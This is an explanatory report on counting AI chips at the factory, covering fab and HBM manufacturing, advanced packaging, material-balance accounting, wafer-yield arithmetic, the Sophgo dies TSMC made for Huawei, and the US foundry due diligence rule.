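# Counting AI chips at the factory: monitoring chip fabs, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

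## How an AI chip is made and why it might be counted at the factory

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Its makers sell it as a package of one or more pieces of logic silicon with stacks of fast memory beside them. Production monitoring means counting these packages and their parts at the factories that make them, to find out how many exist. So far it is mostly a proposal. Researchers suggest it as groundwork for rules on AI, either a government's rules for its own companies or a treaty between rivals, because a limit on what anyone may do with large numbers of AI chips means little if nobody knows how many there are. Outsiders have made rough counts. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped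 roughly 20 million chips by late 2025.

### From blank wafer to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, and most outsource the manufacturing. Designing an advanced chip takes a year or more and produces a set of computer files. The fab, the plant that manufactures chips from those files, makes the first physical objects that can be counted.

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 mm across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the repeated steps. The fab lays down a thin film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, which works like a stencil. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, etching removes the material under the gaps, and the fab then washes the coating off. The fab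 repeats this many times with different masks to make the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. For the finest patterns, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes commercially.

Two features of this process make counting easier. The machines process each wafer as a whole, so it is natural to count wafers inside a fab and to measure activity in wafer starts, where one start is one blank wafer entering the line. The work is also almost fully automated, with tools that carry, align and inspect the wafers, so a detailed record of each wafer's progress very probably exists already.

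Fabricating an advanced chip can take months. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, an older article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, gives an industry average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, with 0.8 days at the best fabs. It forecast that chips of the 5-nanometre generation could need 100 layers. (Generation names are labels for successive manufacturing processes, and smaller numbers are newer.) At those rates, 100 layers would take 100 to 150 days, or about 80 at the best fabs. Analysts often credit TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, with about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, and it makes nearly all leading AI chips.

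Meanwhile, other fabs process the memory wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, wired together through the silicon. A die is one rectangular piece cut from a finished wafer. According to Hsu (2025), of the market research firm TrendForce, the memory maker etches narrow vertical holes into the wafer, fills them with copper, adds wiring and forms solder bumps on the front. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back until the wafer is thin, forms bumps on that side too, removes the carrier, stacks the dies and moulds the stack in resin. A stack holds 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of one base die, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

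Memory makers bond the stacks in different ways, which affects how fast a line can run. One method presses each layer into place at more than 300°C, which lengthens the cycle. Another melts the solder at a lower temperature and fills the gaps with moulding compound. According to TrendForce (2025), the moulding method has about twice the thermal conductivity, which improves both speed and yield (the share of dies or packages that work). TrendForce also says memory makers are turning to foundries, the contract manufacturers of logic chips, for the base die of the newest generation, HBM4. If that becomes the norm, one part of every stack will pass through a logic fab, and inspectors will have a second place to count it.

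High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes longer to make than logic chips. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that making HBM takes more than six months from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than ordinary computer memory, according to the technology news site TweakTown. Manufacturers therefore often start making an accelerator's memory before its logic. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. TrendForce forecast on its market research site, DRAMeXchange, that SK hynix would keep more than half of the market in 2026.

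Logic dies and HBM stacks are joined in advanced packaging. Almost all high-end AI chips go through TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough to carry data between them quickly. The assembly then goes onto a substrate that connects it to the outside world. One Nvidia Blackwell package holds two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks, according to the electronics trade site I-Connect007. When the joining fails, the plant loses both the logic and the memory, so every later count has to allow for these losses.

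Logic dies can travel a long way to be packaged. In 2025 Nvidia and TSMC produced the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States, at TSMC's plant in Arizona. The dies still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. All of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan at the time. Amkor was building a packaging plant in Arizona, which would probably open in 2027 or 2028.

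Manufacturers test the dies before packaging so that they don't attach good memory to a defective processor. After packaging, they run a functional test and then burn-in, a period at extreme temperature and voltage, to eliminate weak units. In its estimates of component use, Epoch AI assumes one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer and about eight more for packaging, final assembly and testing. Including the time in the fab, this gives a total of roughly four and a half to seven and a half months from blank wafer to finished accelerator.

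These delays matter because a count made in one quarter rarely matches sales in the same quarter. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is finished about ten weeks (range 8 to 14) before the chips on it are sold, so it assigns about 77% of the logic in a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. When the industry is growing, anyone who compares wafers and chip sales from the same quarter will find a surplus of wafers and may mistake it for evidence of wrongdoing.

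After packaging, the chips spread out across many companies. Manufacturers mount the packages on circuit boards, usually eight to a server, or 72 to a rack in Nvidia's most popular Blackwell product. Nvidia does only part of this itself. In the method behind its sales estimates, Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers Nvidia had packaged brought in about 20% of its data center revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the others. The chips then go to cloud companies, AI developers, universities and governments, and some are resold.

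### The case for counting upstream

Counting AI chips at the factory takes advantage of how concentrated their production is. A handful of plants make the logic dies, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one company does most of the packaging that joins them. Inspectors at those plants would see nearly every AI chip, or its parts, before the chips were dispersed.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, published in March 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard proposed counting chips at the factory (Shavit, 2023). The count was part of a larger scheme to let governments check whether anyone had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would log traces of their own activity, and inspectors would examine a random sample of them. Sampling works only if the list of chips is complete, since an owner could otherwise train on a secret stockpile. So the scheme needs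 a directory of who owns every chip, and the directory needs a starting total. Shavit thought this total "may be relatively straightforward" to establish by monitoring production lines, as fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. From the fab onward, each holder of a wafer, die or chip would be responsible for it, including if it went missing, until the next holder took over.

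Shavit worried about the middle of this chain because the plants that cut and package wafers were less concentrated than fabs. That is true of chips in general, but it has mostly not held for AI chips. CoWoS became as much of a bottleneck as the fabs, so packaging is now also a plausible place to count them.

In the same year, Mauricio Baker of Stanford studied how inspectors verify declared stocks of nuclear material and sketched an equivalent for chips in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). States would report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each advanced AI chip, along with the machines that make the chips. Baker then went through ways to cheat, including under-reporting a known plant's output, running undeclared machines inside it, building a secret plant and diverting chips in transit, and matched each with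 countermeasures that had some precedent in arms control. Baker offered this to show that verification could work and said explicitly that it was not a policy recommendation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips rather than relying on a search for AI data centers, even though these are large, hot and use a lot of power. Developers are getting better at training one model across separate sites, so a violator could split 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips across 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and could hide among the roughly 500 data centers in the world with capacity above 10 megawatts. A search would also turn up many buildings unrelated to AI, since other work accounted for more than 80% of data center power in the estimate the paper uses. Some of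 the buildings house secret government networks that no state will open willingly. The chip supply chain, by contrast, runs through fewer than 20 fabs.

The argument from hidden sites depends on distributed training working at large scale for a tolerable price. Scher and Thiergart expect that it will, and suggest that even a 30% cost penalty, an illustrative figure rather than a measured one, would not deter a state. More importantly, they write that a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips if it had the chips to begin with. Counting chips at the factory would make it harder for a state to acquire them secretly. Data center monitoring would remain as a second line of defence, and Scher and Thiergart want both. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the same advice in its 2026 *Summary* of the work.

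The concentration of manufacturing is the weaker reason to count chips at the factory, because it can change. After US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei built its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, and a count at TSMC would miss all of them. The kind of pressure that makes a treaty attractive also gives states a reason to build their own factories.

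### What to count, and which products

The same AI chips can be counted as wafers, dies, memory stacks, packages or computing power, and confusing these units produces large errors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies. Each package contains two dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages, the unit a customer installs.

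Packages are the easiest unit to check against a sales record, but they vary widely in how much memory they contain. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and Nvidia's later B300 carries 288, so a million packages could account for anything from 80 million to 288 million gigabytes. A memory total can therefore be converted into a chip count only if the mix of products is known. Counting stacks by eye can also overstate the number in use. IAPS notes that the H100 package shows six memory blocks around the processor, while the most common versions ship with five enabled.

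Quantities of AI chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip counts and computing power can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their computing power doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

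The H100-equivalent is calculated from peak specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI built a separate index for running AI agents that includes both, and on that index world capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. It is also safer to count dies and packages first and convert to H100-equivalents at the end. Items that leave one place have to turn up in another, so the counts can be checked against each other, whereas a figure for computing power depends on the product and on a convention about arithmetic.

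Someone must also decide which products to count, and different defensible choices will give different totals. Shavit included specialised data center chips with fast connections between them and left out gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in US export controls, which are based on total performance, performance per unit of chip area, or marketing for data centers, and note that officials have already had to revise those criteria once. Epoch AI leaves out gaming chips and chips for self-driving cars, and treats sales of one lesser Nvidia data center product, the L40, as zero.

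AI production is harder to separate from other production for logic dies than for HBM or CoWoS packaging, because the same logic fabs make processors for phones and PCs, and AI chips take only a small share of their advanced wafers. HBM and CoWoS go mostly into AI chips. A rule that counted every package containing HBM would be easy to apply on a packaging line and would leave out gaming cards, which use other kinds of memory. The rule would miss a processor designed to keep all its data in memory on the logic die.

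### The material balance

Once the units and the product list are fixed, the basic tool is the material balance, which nuclear inspectors use for uranium and accountants use for almost anything. It compares what should be in a plant with what is there:

$$D = (O + P - X - S) - F$$

*O* is the opening stock, *P* is production, *X* is scrap, *S* is shipments and *F* is the closing stock from a physical count. The part in brackets is the expected stock according to the records. *D* is the difference, and a positive *D* means goods are missing.

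Suppose a small packaging plant has 120 finished chips in its store at the start of a quarter. During the quarter it makes 1,000 more, shreds 40 of them that fail the final test, and ships 900. According to its records, it should have 120 + 1,000 − 40 − 900 = 180 chips left. If inspectors count 180, the count matches the records.

Both sides need to agree beforehand on what each term means. The opening stock should be the number of chips inspectors found last time, not the number the records predicted, or an old loss will carry forward unnoticed. The two sides also need to agree on when a chip counts as produced. If the plant counts chips as they come off the line, *P* is 1,000 and the 40 failures are recorded as scrap. If it counts them after the final test, *P* is 960 and the failures must not be subtracted again, because the records would then predict 140 chips, 40 fewer than the inspectors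 would find.

Inspectors would need to track half-built goods as carefully as finished ones. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods, so an inspector who looked only at finished stock would miss inventory of equal value.

Chips can count as scrap only if they have been physically destroyed. Company accounts are a poor guide to this, because a firm can write off goods that still exist. After the United States restricted exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 chips, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000 to 700,000 working units. AMD wrote down $800 million of a similar product, then reversed $360 million of that after export licences came through and it sold some of the chips. The write-downs were reasonable accounting at the time, but an inspector who recorded those chips as scrap would have lost track of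 hardware that still existed.

Shipments, finally, need a matching receipt from the buyer. Otherwise *S* is only the seller's word.

The invented plant also shows what the balance can miss. In all four cases below, the plant declares the same opening stock, production, scrap and shipments.

| What happened in the quarter | Stock predicted | Stock found | Difference | Chips actually gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
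| Nothing irregular | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone takes 8 chips from the store | 180 | 172 | 8 | 8 |
| Only 30 chips fail; the plant records 40 and keeps 10 good ones | 180 | 180 | 0 | 10 |
| A night shift makes 50 chips off the books and ships them secretly | 180 | 180 | 0 | 50 |

The theft from the store is diversion, the removal of declared goods to an undeclared place, and it shows up in the balance at once. The false scrap is also diversion, but it goes undetected unless someone examines what went into the shredder. The night shift is undeclared production. Its 50 chips never entered the records, so their absence from the shelves creates no discrepancy.

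Evidence about the night shift has to come from the parts it uses. Suppose the plant makes Blackwell-type packages, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The declared 1,000 packages should use 2,000 dies and 8,000 stacks. Another 50 would need 100 more dies and 400 more stacks, which must either be missing from the plant's own store of components or have left a fab and a memory maker without a record. If inspectors keep a balance of parts at all three places and check each plant's shipments against the next plant's receipts, hiding the 50 chips requires false records at three companies, which today are usually in different countries. A government with authority over all three companies would not face this obstacle, and China is trying to build such a supply chain.

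## Counting logic chips from wafer output

The hypothetical packaging plant could hide 50 packages only if a fab had supplied it with 100 unrecorded logic dies. To rule that out, an inspector counts the fab's wafers and works out how many good dies they should have produced. The arithmetic is simple, but outsiders have to estimate two inputs, the yield and the number of wafers.

### From wafers to working dies

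Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some silicon near the rim goes to waste. Fabs also leave a thin ring at the edge unused. Epoch AI assumes a ring of 3 mm, which leaves a usable circle 294 mm across. A common approximation for the number of whole dies that fit inside it is

$$N = \frac{\pi (d/2)^2}{S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where *d* is the usable diameter and *S* is the area of one die. The circle's area divided by the die's area is the number of dies there would be with no waste. The subtraction removes the partial dies around the rim, estimated as the circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

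For a die of 800 mm², about the size of the H100's, this comes to 85 minus 23, or 62. The saw lanes between dies take up a little more room, so 60 candidate dies per wafer is a reasonable estimate. A 100 mm² die, closer to the size of a phone processor, gives about 610.

Not all candidates work. Particles and processing errors leave defects scattered over the wafer, and a large die is more likely to catch one. Suppose that defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, and that a single defect ruins a die. The share of dies with no defect is then

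$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. With an illustrative 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the 800 mm² die has a yield of 67%, or 40 working dies per wafer. On the same line, the 100 mm² die has a yield of 95%.

Real yields differ from this model's predictions. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any, and a common correction for this raises the 67% to about 69%. Designers also build spare blocks into large dies and switch off the faulty ones, so a die with a defect may still be saleable. But a new manufacturing process starts with many more defects and improves over time. Epoch AI estimates that typical yields at advanced nodes are 50% to 85%, and lower for larger dies.

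The count must also allow for the logic dies lost in failed packages. For CoWoS-S, the variety of CoWoS used for the H100's generation, Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages work. Blackwell uses a more complex variety, CoWoS-L, which began with lower yields and which Epoch AI still places below CoWoS-S. The full conversion is

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{units}}{\text{dies per wafer} \times \text{die yield} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

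For an accelerator with two logic dies, the 60 candidate dies count as 30 pairs. The calculation still applies die yield only once, because the manufacturer tests the dies before packaging and joins only good ones.

The table applies the formula to an 800 mm² die, with 60 candidates per wafer and a packaging yield of 95%.

| Die yield | Defects per cm² that would produce it | Working dies per wafer | Wafers per million one-die accelerators | Wafers per million two-die accelerators |
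|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.087 | 30 | 35,100 | 70,200 |
| 67% | 0.050 | 40 | 26,200 | 52,400 |
| 85% | 0.020 | 51 | 20,600 | 41,300 |

So an outsider who knows exactly how many wafers were used to make a known AI chip, but not the yield, can be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of 1.7. An inspector inside the fab could make a better estimate, since the fab tests each die and could show the results.

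Those results need checking too, because a fab can hide working dies by understating its yield, just as a packaging plant can by reporting false scrap. If a fab runs 26,200 wafers at a true yield of 67% but declares 60%, about 110,000 working dies never enter the records. The defect model offers a rough test. If small dies from the same line have a yield of 95%, the defect density must be about 0.05 per square centimetre, and an 800 mm² die should have a yield well above 50%. A declared 60% is harder to challenge. Designs differ in their number of spare blocks and their sensitivity to defects, so a gap of a few points would not prove that the declaration was false, and the inspector would have to examine the rejected dies.

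### Estimating wafers from revenue

TSMC does not publish how many wafers it ships at each node (generation of manufacturing process), but it does disclose each node's share of its wafer revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates wafer counts by dividing each node's revenue by an assumed price per wafer, with central values of $20,000 at 3 nm and $17,500 at 5 nm. At these prices, TSMC's 3 nm revenue of $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025 corresponds to about 400,000 wafers, and its 5 nm revenue of $10.08 billion corresponds to 576,000.

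Epoch AI estimates worldwide wafer output by dividing TSMC's output by its share of advanced capacity. The usual figure of 90% for that share may include 7 nm capacity, so Epoch AI uses it as the central value in a range of 85% to 95%. This gives 445,000 wafers at 3 nm and 640,000 at 5 nm for the quarter. The eight entries for 2025 add up to about 3.83 million wafers worldwide.

The estimate varies considerably with the assumed wafer price and market share. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at $17,000 to $22,000. Combining the lowest price with the smallest market share gives a world 3 nm output of about 554,000 wafers in that last quarter, while combining the highest price with the largest share gives about 383,000. The true figure is probably nearer the middle.

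SemiAnalysis has published estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments, which Epoch AI uses as a cross-check. The last column below gives the average price at which TSMC's revenue would match SemiAnalysis's count.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC's 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI's estimate | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Price that would fit SemiAnalysis's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
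| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's figures are 4% to 13% higher in each quarter and about 8% higher over the year. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may be the reason. TSMC charges different customers different prices, and its mix of 3 nm variants changes, so the real average price probably varies from quarter to quarter. An average near $21,600 would remove the gap for the full year.

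Agreement within 8% is good for market research but loose for monitoring, since 8% of TSMC's 3 nm output is about 93,000 wafers, enough for about 3.5 million accelerators with one 800 mm² die each. Revenue also covers only the wafers that customers paid for, so it would not include wafers that a fab made for itself or for a government without an invoice.

### Why wafer totals say little about AI chips

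Even with an exact wafer total, monitors would still need to know which chips were on the wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest US designers of AI chips, used about 10% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity in 2025, up from about 7% in 2024. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than those four combined.

A separate Epoch AI calculation puts the four designers' share in 2025 at about 12%. It differs from the other mainly because it assumes that logic dies leave the fab 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, rather than 10. It therefore compares 2025's chips with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, when total output was lower, at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. In both versions the four designers used around 350,000 to 420,000 wafers. The percentage varies more between versions than the number of AI wafers does, so anyone quoting the percentage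 needs to state which period of wafer output it uses.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats the other 90% or so, everything outside the four designers, as one unattributed remainder. This remainder includes wafers for Apple and Qualcomm, but also wafers for AI chip designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, as well as unused capacity and errors in the estimates.

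A small part of this remainder could supply many AI chips. One percent of 3.83 million wafers is about 38,000. With 60 candidate dies per wafer, a die yield of 67% and a packaging yield of 95%, those wafers would make about 1.45 million accelerators of the H100's size, or half as many with two dies each. The single-die total would be 1.1 million at a die yield of 50% and 1.8 million at 85%. Scher and Thiergart's imagined violator, with 100,000 H100s, would need about 2,600 wafers, which the world's 3 nm and 5 nm fabs produced every six hours in 2025. The violator would also need HBM and packaging, which are in much shorter supply.

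Fab capacity, quoted in wafer starts per month, is a worse guide than revenue. It measures what a line could process, and a fab may run below capacity or lose wafers along the way. The public figures are also unreliable. OECD's *The chip landscape* draws on databases from SEMI, a trade association, and TechInsights, an analysis firm, and the two databases differ on what particular companies make. For example, Samsung's website lists processes at 4, 5 and 7 nm, but SEMI's database lists none of them. SEMI records one node per fab, often the most advanced the fab can produce, so totals based on its data tend to overstate leading-edge capacity. Neither provider breaks down wafer starts by process type or chip type. The OECD also thinks its figures for China are probably too low. Inspectors could get a firmer upper limit on a fab's output by counting its EUV machines, but the count would not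 show its mix of products.

### Finding the AI wafers in the mix

The fab has better information than any outsider. Each chip design needs its own mask set, the photomasks for all of the chip's layers, so a log of which masks exposed which wafers would give the number of wafers processed for each design. An inspector who could read that log could count wafers for only the few designs that matter, instead of having to consider all 3.83 million. Products sometimes share a mask, mostly for small trial runs, and the inspector would have to divide those wafers between them.

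The log does not show which designs are AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, found design files a poor basis for a rule to identify them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a foundry's contracts may forbid it to analyse a customer's files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from its file. Inspectors from a rival state would meet even more resistance, because the files are among a chip designer's most valuable secrets.

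Die size is easier to establish, since anyone with access to a finished wafer can measure it. An 800 mm² die is too large to be a phone processor, but it could be a server processor or a network switch, so size alone would produce false alarms. Designers can also evade a size limit by splitting a processor into smaller dies and joining them in packaging, as many already do for commercial reasons.

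The fab knows who placed each order. Most AI wafers are made for a few well-known designers, whose orders could be checked against their sales. But a customer can lie about who the chips are for, and in at least one large case TSMC's customer was apparently buying for somebody else.

### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

Strict US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced processes in 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights found that TSMC had nevertheless made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, had ordered the dies as its own products. It has denied doing business with Huawei. The fullest account is in a letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). Citing SemiAnalysis, it puts the order at about $500 million of wafers and millions of dies, all in 2023 and 2024. According to the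 letter, TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

The two figures are consistent. At an illustrative $10,000 a wafer, well below the prices that Epoch AI assumes for 5 nm, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. At 40 working dies each, those wafers hold 2 million.

Counting TSMC's output would not have revealed a problem, because TSMC made the wafers, Sophgo paid for them, and the recorded quantities were correct. Only the descriptions of the product and its user were false. Estimates of AI's share of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers would have missed the dies, because TSMC made them at 7 nm.

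A material balance that continued past the fab might have caught the problem. If Sophgo had been responsible for its dies until the next holder signed for them, as in Shavit's proposal, it would have needed to show about 2 million dies in its own products or in storage. Sophgo could still have lied, but only by inventing receipts from a packaging plant and customers for the finished chips. Instead, the problem emerged only after an outside laboratory examined some of the dies, which by then were in finished Huawei processors.

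### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. Until then a foundry could largely rely on what customers told it, unless it saw one of the warning signs BIS had listed in 2023, such as a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that some chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the controlled level of performance. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a separate packaging company build it into something more powerful.

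The rule reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip, and needs a licence to export it to any country, unless it can overturn the presumption. BIS chose tests that companies can check without trusting the customer's performance figures. A foundry knows at once which node it used, and it can establish the transistor count together with the packaging company. As first written, the rule gave companies these ways out:

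- **The designer has BIS's trust.** BIS keeps a list of approved designers. It also recognises "authorized" designers, with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries and no parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An authorized designer must give the foundry information about its business, including a form for vetting the end user, WSGR explains, and the foundry passes it to BIS.
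- **The foundry packages the chip itself**, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
- **An approved packaging company does the packaging** and makes the same attestation.

The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package, according to ArentFox Schiff. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², so at that density 30 billion transistors would take up roughly 300 mm² of silicon. Because the limit applies to the package, splitting a processor into small dies does not get around it unless the customer can hide where the dies end up.

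The rule provides limited production data. It requires reports from foundries that serve authorized designers, which BIS regards as newer and riskier customers. Most AI chips come from established designers on the approved list, such as Nvidia and AMD, so the reports do not add up to an industry total. They do record, for each order, who is requesting advanced logic and where the dies go for packaging. A counting regime would need the same record for all designers, with quantities.

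The foundry rule's legal footing was unclear for much of 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, another rule it had issued that January, which set licence requirements for AI chips worldwide. The foundry rule relied on one of those requirements. The House Select Committee on China worried that foundries might conclude they no longer had to vet designers outside China, although it believed that TSMC and others had kept doing so. In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier considered the foundry rule still in effect. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date by which authorized designers must apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, an applicant keeps the status for only 180 days.

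In June 2026, two US senators asked for tighter rules to stop foundries from making AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). A new rule that took effect on 19 November formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the foundry presumption, but with fewer ways to overturn it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the change to designers in countries that face a licence requirement for AI chips, which now include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. For designers based in these countries, or with a parent company there, only the designer's own standing with BIS now counts, and an attestation from the foundry or packaging company is no longer enough, according to Lee (2026) in the Korean trade paper ETNews. The change is meant to stop a scheme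 Lee describes, in which a Chinese-funded company in Southeast Asia divides an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and orders them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also looking more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, details that would have mattered in the Sophgo case. Some Chinese AI chip designers had access to its 7 nm process until the day the rule took effect.

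Because the rule judges the customer instead of the chip, it also catches harmless products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, notes that it threatens smartphone, television and car chips made on the same nodes. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so the details may still change.

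## Counting high-bandwidth memory

Counting HBM gives a better estimate of the number of AI chips than counting logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but about 10% of advanced logic wafers, so an inspector counting HBM has few other uses to subtract. Converting memory into a number of chips is difficult because accelerators carry very different amounts of it, and in 2026 designers were considering large changes to those amounts.

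### Building a stack

In an HBM stack, the base die carries signals between the DRAM dies above it and the processor. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, runs about 3,000 copper-filled holes through each layer, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, has 1,024 data connections to the processor, and its successor, HBM4, has 2,048. A stack of eight 24-gigabit (3 GB) DRAM dies, called 8-high, holds 24 GB, and a 12-high stack holds 36 GB.

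One bad die can ruin a stack. If 5% of dies were faulty and the maker stacked them untested, only 54% of 12-high stacks would be free of faults. Makers therefore test the dies on the wafer and stack only the good ones. Bonding causes further losses. If each layer attaches correctly 99% of the time, all the layers are attached correctly in only 89% of 12-high stacks, so makers test the finished stack as well. SK hynix's HBM3E yield is around 70%, as Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing Reuters.

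HBM also uses more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary memory. Its dies are larger for the same capacity, partly because the vertical holes take up space, and stacking adds losses. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Choi Jeong-dong of TechInsights gave a similar explanation at a seminar in South Korea's parliament in September 2026. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Memory Chip Market*, a vendor's market report, gives a rough figure of about three times the wafer area of the same capacity in DDR5, the standard memory of PCs and servers.

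The formula for logic dies can also be used to estimate how many memory wafers are needed. Epoch AI assumes a stack has a footprint of 11 by 11 mm, and about 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 70% of them end up in working 12-high stacks, one wafer yields about 29 stacks, or 1,050 GB, enough for 3.6 accelerators with 288 GB each. A logic wafer with 40 working dies supplies 20 accelerators with two dies each. A secret programme to build 100,000 such accelerators would need about 5,200 logic wafers and 29,000 memory wafers, so the memory would be harder to hide.

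### Where to count

The most useful place to count is the final test of finished stacks, because every stack passes through it and the test separates good stacks from bad. Inspectors could then check this count against the number of parts that went into the stacks.

Suppose a maker uses 12,000 good DRAM dies and declares 1,000 12-high stacks. The same dies could have made 1,500 8-high stacks, and a count of DRAM dies alone would not distinguish the two. A count of base dies would, since each stack has exactly one. Base dies give the number of stacks, and DRAM dies give the number of gigabytes. (Both counts need an allowance for stacks that fail.)

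When a separate foundry makes the base dies for HBM4, inspectors could compare its shipments with the memory maker's receipts. This check would be weaker for Samsung, which has its own foundry business. The next generation, HBM4E, will let customers customise the base die, and Micron has arranged for TSMC to make such dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. A customised base die would also help inspectors work out whose accelerator a stack was meant for.

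### From memory to accelerators

To convert a memory supply into a number of accelerators, allow for the stacks lost in failed packages and divide by the memory per accelerator:

$$\text{accelerators} = \frac{\text{gigabytes supplied} \times \text{packaging yield}}{\text{gigabytes per accelerator}}$$

The table applies this to one billion gigabytes, with a packaging yield of 95%. Nvidia plans to launch Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 but has not finalized its memory configuration, so the last four rows assume that it will have eight stacks, as Rubin does.

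| Accelerator | Stacks | HBM per accelerator | Accelerators per billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 80 GB | 11.9 million |
| H200 | 6 | 141 GB | 6.7 million |
| B200 | 8 | 192 GB | 4.9 million |
| B300 and Rubin | 8 | 288 GB | 3.3 million |
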